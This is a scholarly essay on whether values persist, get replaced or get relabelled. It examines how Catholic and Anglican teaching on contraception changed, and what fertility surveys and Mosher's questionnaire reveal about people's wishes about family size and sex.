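Noonan published a history of the ban on contraception in 1965 and applied its findings in his 1966 article. He argued that Church teachers had formed the ban in response to particular dangers, and that the values it protected could outlast it. The table lists the four values he named, the danger he linked to each, and the evidence that earlier writers gave it as a reason for the ban.

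| Value | Danger | Evidence in earlier writers |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation is good | Religious groups that attacked procreation | Augustine condemned the Manichees for avoiding it altogether |
| Nobody may directly attack innocent life | Societies that held embryonic life cheap and did not clearly distinguish contraception from abortion | Jerome called the use of contraceptive potions by unmarried girls homicide |
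| Spouses must respect each other's dignity | Marriages that women had not freely chosen and in which husbands could exploit them | Noonan quotes none |
| Sexual love is holy in marriage | The association of contraception with adultery and fornication | Mixed, since the same writers distrusted marital desire |

The first two values were stated reasons for the ban. Noonan seems to have inferred the third. He writes that the rule "functioned" to protect some values and "operated" to protect the wife's dignity, but a rule can have good effects that nobody intended. The fourth value is harder to find in the early sources. Ambrose, Jerome and Augustine all held that a Christian could lawfully begin intercourse only to have children. They would not have needed that rule if they had thought marital love holy enough to justify intercourse by itself.

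Theologians began to attack the rule in the fifteenth century, and by the end of the eighteenth it was defunct. They had also stopped treating contraception as homicide. Two of the main reasons for the ban on contraception had weakened or disappeared before anyone in Rome proposed to lift it.

Noonan also judged that the ban on contraception had less authority behind it than the ban on usury once had. No general council had condemned contraception, and no New Testament text clearly did. The main Old Testament passage is the story of Onan, whom God kills after he avoids fathering a child for his dead brother, and interpreters disagree about whether his offence was contraception, disobedience or deceit. Noonan thought the teaching on contraception might soon change much as the teaching on usury had. The ban on contraception has nevertheless outlasted the better-supported ban on usury, so documentary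 support was a poor guide to which rule would last.

### The Anglican decision of 1930

Anglican bishops had addressed contraception earlier. In 1920 the Lambeth Conference, their periodic worldwide meeting, issued an "emphatic warning" against unnatural means of avoiding conception, as quoted in The North American Anglican's *Anglican Pastoral Theology and Contraceptives*. Ten years later the bishops voted 193 to 67 to allow methods other than abstinence. They required a clearly felt moral obligation to limit or avoid parenthood and a morally sound reason for not abstaining completely, according to the Anglican Communion Office's *Resolutions Archive from 1930* (2005). They condemned contraception for selfishness, luxury or mere convenience, and still described procreation as the primary purpose of marriage.

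The bishops were fairly candid about the change. According to EBSCO's account of the conference, a background paper acknowledged a strong Christian tradition against contraception but found no basis for it in the New Testament or in the rulings of any ecumenical council. The bishops presented the "Christian principles" for choosing a method as constant and let the choice itself change.

The stated principles may not fully explain the reversal. Moeller, in *Eugenics and the approval of birth control at the 1930 Lambeth Conference*, argues that Theodore Woods, Bishop of Winchester, was chiefly responsible for it. Woods thought that people would listen to the Church's higher teachings on marriage and procreation only if it modernised its position. He also hoped for more births among the English middle and upper classes, whom he considered eugenically desirable. If Moeller is right, Woods valued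 procreation before and after the vote, which fits the persistence view. But his eugenic reason does not appear in the resolutions on marriage, and few Anglicans now would want to call it a true value of their Church.

Pope Pius XI answered in December 1930 with the encyclical *Casti connubii*, a letter on marriage. He accused unnamed others of openly departing from an uninterrupted Christian tradition. He then declared that a married couple violates the law of God and of nature whenever they deliberately deprive sex of its power to create life.

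### The commission of 1966

Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control in 1963, and his successor enlarged it. By 1966 its theologians had divided. Six of them set out the majority's case in a final report, which thirteen other theologians and several experts also signed. Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966), in *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control*, argued that the tradition had always intended to protect two values, the good of procreation and the rectitude of marital intercourse. They held that both values applied to the marriage as a whole. A couple who raised children generously and used contraception to space them would respect procreation, even though they made some acts infertile. Selfishly refusing to have children would remain a grave sin. They ruled out abortion altogether and sterilisation in general.

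The majority drew one of their arguments from Pope Pius XII, who in 1951 had approved of couples limiting intercourse to infertile days if they had serious reasons. Such couples want the sexual act but intentionally exclude its reproductive effect. The majority inferred that the papacy had already accepted separating the two.

Fuchs and colleagues wrote that the new elements in their proposal had already been present in the tradition, where they were "undifferentiated but not denied". This description is close to the definition of a bundled value. On their account, earlier teachers had upheld fruitful marriages and fruitful acts together and had not needed to say which mattered more.

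However, some earlier teachers had not left the question open. Augustine wrote that it was shameful for a man to lie with his wife while avoiding the conception of children. And if the new elements include the worth of intercourse as an expression of love, they contradict the old rule that only procreation could justify beginning intercourse. The majority could answer that Augustine was fighting the Manichees, who rejected procreation altogether, and never considered a couple with five children who wanted to delay a sixth. That may be true. His words cover such a couple, but we can't tell from them what he would have said about the couple if the Manichees had never existed.

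The *Minority Report of the Papal Commission* reduced the dispute to whether contraception is always seriously evil, and held that the Church had always answered yes. It relied on the history in Noonan's book, which it called an "excellent work", as evidence that the ban had never changed, although Noonan used the book to argue that it could.

They then rejected several attempts to explain the ban by past circumstances:

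- Some people said that the Church had needed larger populations. The minority replied that Augustine and Aquinas both thought the earth sufficiently populated already.
- Others said that older theologians had mistakenly believed every sexual act to be fertile. The minority pointed out that those theologians knew about intercourse during pregnancy and old age.
- A third explanation was that the ban depended on the discarded rule that spouses must intend to have children. But breaking that rule was only a venial, or lesser, sin, whereas contraception was a grave one. The minority compared this explanation to saying that a murderer deserves execution because he borrowed the weapon without permission.

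The last reply is a good objection to any claim that the ban fell with the rule about intention. The minority themselves argued that the generative act, as the immediate cause of life, shares in the inviolability of human life. They noted that theologians had compared contraception to homicide until the eighteenth century and that some bishops still did so in the twentieth. But they conceded that the commission would not have been necessary if they had clear and cogent arguments from reason alone.

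Much of the minority's case therefore rested on the constancy of the teaching. They argued that the Church could not have imposed so heavy a burden in Christ's name for centuries if Christ had not imposed it. They also rejected the view that the ban had been right for its time, because the Anglican bishops had said the same in 1930 and Pius XI had condemned them for it. If the Church now agreed, it would have to admit that the Holy Spirit had assisted the Anglicans instead. This is a serious difficulty for someone who shares the minority's beliefs about the Church, but it gives other people no reason to think that earlier theologians ultimately cared about the act rather than the goods.

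### *Humanae Vitae*

The pope sided with the minority two years later. In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI (1968) rejected the majority's proposal that the purpose of procreation belongs to married life as a whole, and held that "each and every marital act" must keep its intrinsic relationship to procreation. His reason was that God has joined two meanings in the act, the union of the spouses and procreation, and people may not separate them on their own initiative. He wrote that the Church did not make this law, so it can only guard and interpret it.

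Paul VI still allowed couples with good reasons for avoiding children to have sex only on infertile days. He acknowledged that these couples clearly intend to avoid children, just as couples who use contraceptives do. In his view, however, couples who rely on infertile days use a faculty as nature provides it, while those who use contraceptives obstruct a natural process. The way a couple treat the act must therefore stay constant, while their wish for a child and the likelihood of one may vary.

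This also kept only part of the older teaching. A fifth-century couple who followed Augustine would have intended to have children, left the sexual act unaltered and had a fruitful marriage, so they did not need to ask which of the three mattered most to the Church. Paul VI still required couples to leave the act unaltered, but he did not revive the requirement to intend children. The majority kept the fruitful marriage and would have dropped the other two as general requirements. Meanwhile, according to the encyclopedia entry *Humanae Vitae*, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council had stopped calling procreation the "primary end" of marriage, a ranking that the Anglicans had kept when they approved contraception.

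| Who | What they said must stay constant | What they allowed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lambeth bishops, 1930 | Christian principles, with procreation as the primary purpose of marriage | The methods a couple may use |
| Noonan | Four goods that the ban protected | The absolute ban |
| Fuchs and colleagues | The good of procreation and the rectitude of intercourse, across the whole marriage | The demand that every act be open to procreation |
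| Commission minority | The judgment that contraception is always seriously evil | The explanation of that judgment, and the teaching on sexual desire |
| Paul VI | The link between union and procreation in every act | The number and timing of children |

The Catechism of the Catholic Church, which John Paul II issued in 1992, repeats *Humanae Vitae*'s rule against contraception. The rule had not changed when Leo XIV became pope in 2025.

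The relabelling view predicts that groups which keep different parts of a bundle will each describe their own part as the original, and these groups did. The timing fits less well, because the commission's two factions wrote before the pope had decided anything. Each used a claim about what the Church had always valued to argue for what should survive. The later explanations of usury come closer to relabelling, because their authors already knew that the Church had accepted interest.

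The documents give strong evidence that earlier theologians condemned contraception, but they do not show whether those theologians would have kept condemning it if they had believed that it threatened none of the goods they cared about. The minority would say yes, because the theologians called the act evil in itself. The majority would say that the theologians called it that because they had only ever seen it threaten those goods.

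### Newman's tests

Catholics already had criteria for judging such disputes. John Henry Newman wrote *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* in 1845, in his last days as an Anglican, to explain how the Catholic Church could teach doctrines that the first Christians had not stated. He proposed seven tests, or "notes", for telling a genuine development from a corruption. Newman Reader's *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* lists them under the names he gave them in a later edition: preservation of type, continuity of principles, power of assimilation, logical sequence, anticipation of its future, conservative action upon its past, and chronic vigour. Roughly, a genuine development keeps the character and principles of the original idea while absorbing new material. It follows from earlier teaching, is hinted at there, protects that teaching instead of reversing it,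 and stays vigorous for a long time.

Three of these bear directly on usury and contraception. To apply continuity of principles, someone must first decide what the principle was, which is the point in dispute. Accepting interest passes this test if the principle was fairness in exchange, but fails if it was that a lender may take nothing beyond the sum he lent. The majority's proposal on contraception passes if the principle was fruitful marriage, but fails if it was respect for each marital act.

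Newman's test of "anticipation of its future" looks more promising. A modern historian can see early hints of lawful interest in the partnerships, annuities and compensation that theologians allowed in 1450. But a theologian of that year could have found equally good hints of a stricter future, such as Gregory IX's ruling on the sea loan. In 1966 the majority could cite the Church's approval of limiting sex to infertile days, and Rome's advice to confessors between 1842 and 1886 not to disturb couples who used contraception in good faith and would not change. The minority could cite Pius XII's statement that the ban would hold "tomorrow and always". It is much easier to tell which of these were hints once the outcome is known. According to CBCEW's *Development of Doctrine*, a summary from the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, Newman held something similar, that the Church at any one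 time may not be fully aware of what its beliefs imply.

Conservative action upon its past is easier to apply in advance, because the test is whether a new teaching would reverse an old one. But it would have counted against two changes that the Church now accepts. In 1450 it would have counted against allowing interest, since lenders would be free to do what councils had punished. A defender could say that the Church still condemned charging for the loan alone and merely recognised more grounds for other charges. Benedict XIV's letter of 1745 supports that defence, but the present definition of usury as excessive interest does not. The test would also have counted against Pius XII's approval of limiting sex to infertile days, if anyone had applied it while the Fathers' rule about intention was still in force. Applied in 1966, it favours *Humanae Vitae* over the majority.

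The commission's debate was close to a trial of tests like Newman's before the outcome was known. Its members argued about principles, precedents and reversals, though they did not set out to apply his list. The theologians among them worked from the same documents but disagreed about what the Church had always valued.

O'Neil thinks Newman's theory is of limited help in moral questions. The doctrine of the Trinity became more precise in stages, none of which contradicted the one before it, whereas lending at interest went from forbidden to lawful. O'Neil's conditional is meant to deal with reversals like that, and he explains the changes in Catholic teaching on slavery and religious liberty in a similar way. But someone who can choose the condition afterwards can write a suitable conditional for almost any reversal. The explanation is more convincing when an earlier writer stated the condition,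 as Aquinas nearly did for usury.

The same method could also support a change that O'Neil does not want. The majority cited new knowledge in biology, psychology and demography, and could have said that the old ban rested on a mistaken view of what contraception does to a marriage. The minority agreed that new circumstances can change what an act is, and gave the example of heart surgery, which once amounted to homicide and is now legitimate. But they held that the right use of the generative faculty follows from human nature itself, which does not change with circumstances. They therefore rejected the majority's view that contraception had changed in the same way.

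## Did people want smaller families before modern contraception?

The Church's archives contain much more about what theologians thought married couples should want than about what the couples wanted. Demographers have tried to find out what couples wanted from parish registers and, since the mid-twentieth century, from interviews. They usually ask whether contraceptives satisfied an existing wish for fewer children or whether people first had to acquire that wish, which is a narrower question than whether people cared more about sex or about children.

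Demographers call a wish that exists before the means of satisfying it "latent demand". The persistence view predicts that there was plenty of latent demand for smaller families before modern contraception. The replacement view predicts that people wanted large families for as long as they had them. The relabelling view predicts that people's early answers about family size were unsettled and depended on how someone asked.

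### Birth control before the pill

European couples were limiting the size of their families long before the pill reached the market in 1960. The fertility of married women in France fell by nearly half between 1740 and 1891, and by 1931 it had fallen by almost two-thirds. Most of Europe followed between about 1870 and 1930. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, and to a lesser extent on condoms, sponges and pessaries.

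Withdrawal is far older than the fertility decline, yet few couples seem to have used it to stop at a chosen number of children. The French demographer Louis Henry called fertility without deliberate birth control "natural fertility" and identified 13 populations that he thought had it. As *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations* points out, researchers of the 1960s to 1980s did not check whether births in those populations were uncontrolled. The paper tests this using twins, who give a couple one more child than they could have planned. Couples aiming for a certain number should have fewer births afterwards to compensate, while couples with no such aim should carry on as before. The paper finds no sign that couples adjusted before the decline. The test would miss couples who only put off births when times were hard, but the paper argues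 that it would be odd for families to respond to a bad harvest and not to already having many children.

Couples behaved differently once the decline in fertility was under way. *Agency in Fertility Decisions in Western Europe During the Demographic Transition* follows individual couples over time and finds that their later childbearing depended on how many of their earlier children had survived and on the mix of boys and girls. These couples were making decisions about family size using methods that predate modern contraception.

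This is evidence against the simplest form of the persistence view, that couples always wanted few children and lacked only the technology. But the twins test measures only what couples did. Withdrawal depends on the husband, and many people thought it sinful. In a parish register, a wife who dreaded another pregnancy but had no method that her husband and her priest would accept would look the same as a wife who wanted ten children.

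Birth rates can fall without anyone's values changing. A couple who want three children to reach adulthood need about six births if half of all children die young, but only three if nearly all survive. *Agency in Fertility Decisions* agrees with the demographer Karen Mason that "without a mortality decline, a fertility decline is highly unlikely". But lower mortality can't be the whole explanation, because births also fell in some European provinces where infant mortality was still high.

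### Whether people had a number in mind

In 1973, Ansley Coale, who led Princeton University's study of the European fertility decline, set out three preconditions for a lasting fall in fertility. First, births must be within "the calculus of conscious choice", meaning that people must regard the number of children they have as something to decide. Only then does it matter whether couples see some advantage in having fewer children and have effective methods of limiting births. A farmer might plan his planting and his daughters' marriages carefully without ever asking himself how many children to have.

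Etienne van de Walle (1992), in *Fertility transition, conscious choice, and numeracy*, went further, arguing that before fertility declined people had no clear idea of how many children they wanted, so having a number in mind was itself new. In his view, a decline in fertility "cannot take place without such conceptualizing".

If he was right, family size is more like honour than like contraception, because the idea of a target number of children would be new. Asking a woman in 1700 how many children she wanted would be like asking a Greek of Homer's time whether he valued reputation or integrity. She could not have had a hidden wish for exactly three children if she had never thought of the number as something to decide.

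A woman with no target number of children could still have wished not to have another. *Pathways to Low Fertility* objects that van de Walle may have reversed the order of events in some parts of the world. It describes a pattern it calls curtailment, in which people begin to stop childbearing earlier, without any target and regardless of how many children they already have. On this account, families shrink first and people start thinking in numbers later, because the choice between one child and two matters more to a couple's life than the choice between seven and eight. The paper accepts that limiting births by number played a part in every country it examined where women now have fewer than four children on average.

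### "It's up to God"

Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of household surveys in poorer countries, ask mothers exactly how many children they would choose to have in their whole lives if they could go back to the time before they had any. Some women reply that they don't know or that it is up to God. In the 1970s, more than a quarter of women in some countries gave non-numeric answers like these to questions about family size.

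Frye and Bachan (2017), in *The demography of words*, studied these non-numeric answers in 32 countries from 1993 to 2011. They modelled the countries separately and together to see which women gave such answers and when the answers became rarer. Non-numeric answers fell most steeply in the early stages of a country's fertility decline. The most consistent predictors were a woman's education and whether she knew about contraception.

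The timing is roughly what van de Walle would expect. The link with knowledge of contraception is a problem for the view that the wish for fewer children always comes first, since a woman may have little reason to settle on a number until she learns that births can be prevented. Schooling could also explain the link, because it may make women more familiar with numbers, contraceptives and survey interviews. If a woman did acquire a number where she had none, she did not replace an earlier goal. The replacement view is then only half right, and there may be no answer to how many children she "really" wanted before.

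Hayford and Agadjanian (2011), in *Uncertain future, non-numeric preferences, and the fertility transition*, interpret such answers differently. They analysed a 2006 survey of married women aged 18 to 40 in 56 villages of Gaza province in southern Mozambique. The province had one of the highest rates of HIV infection in the world, and many of the men worked in South Africa. About 70% of the women wanted more children, and 20% of these women gave no number when asked how many more.

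Older theories treated an answer like "up to God" as a sign of fatalism. Hayford and Agadjanian proposed that a woman may decline to say how many children she wants because she can't predict whether she or her children will live, or whether there will be money for school. If so, women in less secure circumstances should give such answers more often.

| Circumstance | Share giving no number, less secure | Share giving no number, more secure |
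|---|---|---|
| Mothers in the village who had lost a child | 24% (over 35% of mothers) | 14% (under 25% of mothers) |
| Electricity in the household | 21% (no) | 11% (yes) |
| Life since the husband migrated | 23% (worse) | 15% (better) |
| Suspects her husband of infidelity | 14% (yes) | 22% (no) |

The links with child deaths and electricity remained when Hayford and Agadjanian allowed for other differences between the women, and the link with unsuccessful migration remained but was weaker. The result on infidelity was the opposite of what they had predicted. They also considered whether women who gave no number simply wanted a great many children. One finding against this is that women with electricity were more likely both to want another child and to name a number. Schooling fits either theory, since 27% of women who had never been to school gave no number, compared with 12% of those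 with five or more years of schooling.

The study did not directly measure how uncertain the women felt. Its twelve interviewers also differed significantly in how many non-numeric answers they recorded, so whether a woman was recorded as having a number depended partly on who interviewed her. Adjusting for this did not change the other results.

If Hayford and Agadjanian are right, a woman who gives a non-numeric response may still have a stable value. She may want enough grown children to support her in old age but not know how many births that will take. She is less like de Blanc's agent than she first appears, because she knows what she wants and lacks only a forecast.

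Other explanations probably hold for other women. In *Attitudes and perceptions towards postpartum contraceptive use among seroconcordant partners with HIV*, a study of couples elsewhere in rural Mozambique, a woman of 27 says the number of children "could be four", but worries about feeding even that many. A man of the same age says that his religion calls family planning a sin, so the number depends on God. Researchers usually put "don't know" and "up to God" in the same category, although they are quite different states of mind. Respondents who give a number may not have a target either. Tom Pullum of the DHS staff, replying in JonKoch's forum thread *Item V613 of the Recode* (2023), suggests that answers of 20 or more could be read as non-numeric.

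Hruschka also suggests that people may care about the timing of births but not much about the total number. Hayford and Agadjanian note that birth rates in parts of Africa began to fall while many people still had no numerical goal. Van Tintelen and Stulp (2024), in *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences*, found considerable uncertainty among Dutch women too, so it is not confined to poor countries. *How real are reproductive goals* (2015) argues that such uncertainty is genuine and that a preferred family size may be "a discovery rather than a goal". A mother may learn that two children are enough by having two, in which case her later answer accurately describes what she wants now but does not show what she wanted at twenty.

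### The family-planning surveys

From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers in many poor countries asked people what they knew and thought about birth control and whether they used it. They repeatedly found women who said they wanted no more children but used no contraception. Supporters of family-planning programmes took this gap as a measure of latent demand for contraception. If they were right, governments could lower birth rates by supplying clinics and contraceptives, without persuading people to want fewer children.

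Critics replied that the interviewers had helped create the wish they recorded. A villager who had never thought about an ideal number of children had to name one for an educated visitor, and could often guess which answer the visitor hoped for. Researchers call the tendency to give the hoped-for answer courtesy bias. Mahmood Mamdani gave a well-known example in *The Myth of Population Control* (1972). He visited a village in Punjab where a Harvard project had handed out contraceptive tablets in the 1950s. Villagers told him they had accepted the tablets to be polite and had not used them.

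People may have invented answers for the interviewer in some surveys, but that doesn't explain why stated wishes predict later births. According to Hayford and Agadjanian, a series of studies prompted by these doubts largely confirmed that answers about family size were meaningful. *An Assessment of Childbearing Preferences in Northern Malawi* compared what people said with what they later did. The wish to stop having children predicted behaviour about as well as it had in Egypt, Morocco and Pakistan, but the wish to postpone a birth predicted behaviour only weakly over three years. The wish to stop was therefore probably real in many cases, even if people sometimes made up their ideal number of children on the spot.

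### Pritchett's argument

In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), Lant Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, reopened the dispute. He argued that women in high-fertility countries have many children because they want many, and that access to contraception makes little difference. Using data from dozens of countries, he compared each country's total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) with three measures of what women wanted.

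| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Share of the differences between countries it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideal number | From the number women name as their ideal | 65% |
| Desired fertility | From actual births, minus those beyond each woman's ideal | 92% |
| Wanted fertility | From actual births, sorted into wanted and unwanted by whether women now want another child | 89% |

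On the second and third measures, each additional child women wanted was associated with about 0.9 additional births. Pritchett concluded that even if contraceptive access explained everything that desires did not, it would account for at most 10% of the differences in fertility between countries.

He expected two objections. One was that mothers may claim to have wanted children they did not plan. He answered it by looking at whether women wanted more children, a question that gives them no reason to justify past births. Among women with four living children, only 3% in Cameroon wanted no more, compared with 89% in Colombia. When he used these answers to correct his estimates, the results for desired and wanted fertility hardly changed. He also noted that many mothers readily admit to having more children than they wanted. In Trinidad and Tobago, 70% of women with six or more children gave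 an ideal number lower than the number they had.

The other objection was that women without contraceptives cannot say what they would want if they had them. Pritchett replied that people can say how tall they would like to be, though they cannot control their height. This is a good answer for women who understand the alternative, but it is less convincing for a woman who has never seen anyone live with only two grown children. She has seen people of other heights, but not a family of that size. Pritchett also pointed to Ghana, where 64% of married women knew of the pill and only 33% knew of withdrawal, yet 1.9% of women used the pill. He took this to show that more women knew of modern methods than wanted to use them, although cost, side effects or a disapproving husband could explain some of the low use.

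His best evidence comes from an experiment in the Matlab region of Bangladesh. In one area, family-planning workers visited every household every two weeks with advice and supplies. In a comparison area, the organisers intervened as little as they could. Between 1975 and 1990, the average ideal family size fell from 4.4 to 3.1 in the area with visits and from 4.5 to 3.2 in the other. The supplies evidently didn't create the wish for fewer children, since it grew just as much without them.

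But women in the visited area of Matlab also began to use far more contraception, and Pritchett accepts that the experiment showed some independent effect on fertility. Women who wanted the same number of children behaved differently when someone brought them contraceptives, as we would expect if there was latent demand. Stated goals changed too, since the average ideal family size fell by 1.3 children in both areas. The persistence view therefore fits some couples' wishes. The replacement view fits the fall in the average ideal, unless it fell only because parents expected more of their children to live.

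Pritchett's two strongest correlations use measures of desired fertility that subtract unwanted births from the births women actually had, so the measures are bound to resemble actual fertility wherever few births count as unwanted. The match was still not guaranteed, because if countries had differed mainly in unwanted births, desired fertility would have been similar everywhere and would have explained none of the differences in actual fertility. But the only measure that doesn't start from actual births accounts for 65% of those differences rather than 90%.

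Pritchett attributes the lower figure mostly to measurement error, some of it from non-numeric responses. In Yemen, 30% of women said the number was up to Allah, and the average ideal of 5.5 excludes them. Pritchett assumes the true average was higher. But Hayford and Agadjanian cite tests from Guatemala and North India in which women who gave no number did not seem to want especially large families, so excluding such women may not lower the average as he assumes.

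### The replies to Pritchett

In *The Impact of Population Policies*, Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) agreed that social and economic conditions are very important but denied that family-planning programmes have only a small effect. Later tests have had mixed results, and campaigners on each side report those that support their position. *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, published by the socially conservative advocacy group C-Fam, describes a re-test by Günther and Harttgen that mostly confirmed Pritchett's findings but also found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able to have the number of children they wanted. The Overpopulation Project's *How a survey in developing countries might reveal hidden fertility norms* cites John Bongaarts, who found in 2020 that the strength of a country's family-planning programme had a slightly larger effect on African fertility than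 women's education did.

Comparing countries at a single point in time is of limited help, because a country can have low fertility and high contraceptive use whichever came first. *Fertility Preferences and Contraceptive Change in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries* frames the issue as whether contraceptive use rises because more women want to avoid pregnancy or because more women are acting on a wish they already had.

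*Assessing Trends in the Desire to Avoid Pregnancy* finds that the share of women who want to delay or stop childbearing has risen by only 0.3 percentage points a decade, and that in most places it was above 70% to begin with. This is weaker evidence for the persistence view than it first appears, because a woman can want to avoid pregnancy, and could use contraception to do so, without wanting a small family. For example, the share includes women who want to wait two years before having a sixth child.

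The overall share can also stay flat while wishes change a good deal. Suppose half the mothers in a country have two children and half have six. If 20% of the mothers of two and 80% of the mothers of six want to stop having children, the total is 50%. A generation later, those shares have risen to 40% and 90%, but 80% of mothers now have two children and only 20% have six, so the total is still 50%. The same paper acknowledges that ideal family size has fallen and that women with a given number of children have become more likely to want no more.

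N-IUSSP's *Fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in the developing world* summarises work by Bongaarts and John Casterline, which found that unplanned births are least common in countries where desired family size is either high or low, and most common in between. Where women want six children, few births exceed that number. Desired family size then falls faster than couples change their behaviour, though they later catch up. This suggests that most of the unmet demand for smaller families arises during the decline in fertility rather than before it.

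When fertility started to fall in Asia and Latin America, people already wanted fewer children than they were having. In sub-Saharan Africa the gap was small, and in several countries the average ideal was higher than the number of children women had. The persistence view therefore has a better case in Asia and Latin America than in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Period and cohort dynamics in fertility norms*, White, Hall and Wolff compared four Kenyan surveys from 1978 to 1998 and found that ideal family size fell fastest between 1984 and 1989. Five years is a short time for one generation of mothers to replace another, so many Kenyan women probably named a smaller number than they would have a few years earlier.

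### The spread of new ideas

John Cleland and Christopher Wilson argued in 1987 that economic theories of the demand for children fit the historical record badly. Birth rates began to fall in places with very different levels of wealth and industry, and the fall then spread quickly among people who shared a language or culture. The Princeton study had found that fertility could drop in European provinces where incomes had not yet risen much, if they had close ties to more secular provinces with the same language. Cleland and Wilson thought that the spread of knowledge and ideas explained this pattern better than changes in what children cost or earned.

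The argument supports different views depending on which ideas spread. Cleland and Wilson were mostly concerned with birth control, including whether couples knew of it and thought it acceptable within marriage. A Flemish wife in 1890 who had long wanted no more children might learn from a cousin that respectable couples practise withdrawal. She would still have the same wish, and only her sense of what is allowed would have changed. Her neighbour might learn from the same cousin that modern families have three children and begin to want three, which would be a new goal. A birth register would show the same thing for both women, and since nobody interviewed them, a historian would need letters or diaries to tell the two cases apart.

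Both kinds of change may well have happened in the same village. According to AcaWiki's summary of Karen Mason's essay *Explaining Fertility Transitions*, theories of fertility decline have tended to fail because they assume that every decline has the same one or two causes.

### The American ideal-family-size question

For decades, the US General Social Survey has asked Americans how many children they think is ideal for a family. Two is the most common answer, but in recent years many more people have replied "as many as you want". In 2025, the sociologist Philip Cohen explained that the main cause of this increase was a change in how people take the survey.

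Between 2004 and 2018, interviewers questioned 80 to 90% of respondents in person. They did not offer "as many as you want" as an option, but recorded it if someone volunteered it. In 2021, because of the pandemic, 88% of respondents answered online and the rest by telephone, and in 2022 the online share was 46%. The web version lists "as many as you want" as an option, and far more people now choose it. The survey's codebook calls this a "classic example" of how a question differs when an interviewer asks it and when people read it on a screen.

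The share of Americans who give a non-numeric response on a screen can't be compared with the share who gave one unprompted to an interviewer. The apparent shift from numbers to non-numeric responses, the reverse of the change Frye and Bachan recorded, therefore doesn't show that Americans have stopped believing in an ideal family size. Perhaps some have become less willing to tell others how many children to have.

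Some people in the discussion wanted to drop the "as many as you want" option or follow it with a request for a number, as pollsters do when they ask undecided voters which way they lean. Others said that the option was their honest answer and that pressing them for a number would record a view they did not hold. Cohen also stressed that the question is about families in general, so it doesn't measure how many children respondents want for themselves. One participant doubted that most respondents notice the difference.

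Two questions about a woman's own wishes can also give very different results. Casterline and Han studied how many of 295,854 women aged 44 to 48 in 78 countries had ended their childbearing years with fewer children than they desired. They found far more when they compared each woman's ideal number of children with the number she had than when they used her answer about wanting another child. A woman may name five as her ideal, have three, and not want a fourth. Her answers can be consistent, because wanting a baby at 46 is different from having hoped for five children at 20. But a researcher would conclude from the first answer that she had fewer children than she wanted, and from the second that she didn't.

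The problem matters more when the changes are small. *Falling Fertility*, a 2026 paper on high-income countries, reports that the average ideal fell from 2.42 children in 2012 to 2.31 in 2022. That drop could be a real change in what people want, but moving a survey online mid-decade could create or hide a change of the same size. The same American may sincerely say "two" to an interviewer and tick "as many as you want" at home.

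## What surveys show about past attitudes to sex without procreation

Nobody ran the survey that Armstrong imagined, which would have asked people about sex without procreation before they had contraception. The closest is a questionnaire that Clelia Duel Mosher, an American physician, gave to about 45 married women between 1892 and 1920. She never published the answers. Carl Degler, a historian at Stanford, found the forms in the university's archives in 1973 and described them in an article the next year.

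In the surveys of family size, women answered questions about children but few about sex. Mosher asked about sex directly, and many of her respondents explained their answers in their own words.

### Mosher's questionnaire

Mosher began the survey as a 28-year-old biology student at the University of Wisconsin. A mothers' club had asked her to speak about marriage, and since she was single, she turned to its members for information. She kept collecting forms at Stanford and at medical school, and again after 1910 as Stanford's medical adviser to women.

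American Heritage's *The Mosher Report* describes a nine-page questionnaire, with many early questions about family and medical history. In the second half, Mosher asked each woman how much she had known about sex before marriage, whether she felt desire, whether she always had an orgasm, how often she had intercourse and how often would be ideal. Mosher also asked about the "true purpose of intercourse", including whether it was a necessity for men or for women, and whether it was for pleasure, reproduction or something else.

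*Rudimentary Contraceptive Methods and the American Transition to Marital Fertility Control, 1855-1915* (David and Sanderson, 1986) counts 44 women on 48 survey forms, because some answered more than once. Most had professional husbands, many of whom taught at universities. About three-quarters of the women had studied beyond high school, at a time when most Americans never reached high school. Nearly all were mothers, and most were born before 1870.

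These women already had contraception, but it was unreliable. Of the 41 who answered the question about it, 37 had tried to prevent conception. Douching was the most common method, followed by keeping to supposedly safe days, condoms and withdrawal. Doctors disagreed about which days were safe. Some told women to avoid intercourse during menstruation and in the weeks before and after it, which left the days when they were most likely to conceive.

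The economists David and Sanderson argue that couples made up for unreliable contraception by having less sex. Women aged 25 to 34 reported intercourse about four times a month, well below the frequency that comparable women reported to Alfred Kinsey's interviewers in the 1940s. David and Sanderson calculated that a couple using no contraception who cut intercourse from twelve times a month to four would reduce their expected number of births by only 10%. If the couple used a method that failed one time in four, the same restraint would reduce it by about 45%.

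So these women had a reason to avoid sex even if they valued it for itself. *The Sex Scholar* (Stanford Magazine, 2010) quotes one of them, born in 1860, who described this conflict on her form. She and her husband believed in intercourse "for its own sake", but they abstained for long periods when they would not accept even a slight risk of pregnancy, and she felt that they were losing what kept them closest. The persistence view predicts this conflict, and she described it decades before the pill could have given her a reason to reinterpret her past.

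Women past childbearing offer another test, because they could have sex without procreation whether or not they had contraception. Several of Mosher's respondents still desired intercourse after menopause. Her respondents aged 45 to 59 reported having it about as often as women of that age did in the 1940s, while younger respondents reported having it much less often than their 1940s counterparts. David and Sanderson suggest that couples became less restrained once pregnancy was no longer a risk. However, Mosher interviewed nearly all the women under 45 in the 1890s and most of the older women after 1910. The older women may have had more sex because they no longer feared pregnancy, or because attitudes had loosened by then.

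Other respondents held the opposite view. Time's *The Sexes* reports that a woman who had been married for seven years by 1892 thought the ideal was abstinence except for reproduction, although she usually had an orgasm and felt "exceedingly well" the next day. Another woman, born in 1867, had believed before marriage that sex was only for reproduction, but had since changed her mind. If she remembered correctly, she replaced one value with another because of her experience of marriage, not because of a new technology.

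A woman born in 1862 thought that a marriage without a strong desire for children was legalised prostitution. Yet she practised withdrawal and wished that every child could be the result of a conscious choice. Her answers are consistent if she thought that a marriage should aim at children but that each sexual act need not. In that case, she was living by the same distinction that the majority on the papal commission of 1966 later made.

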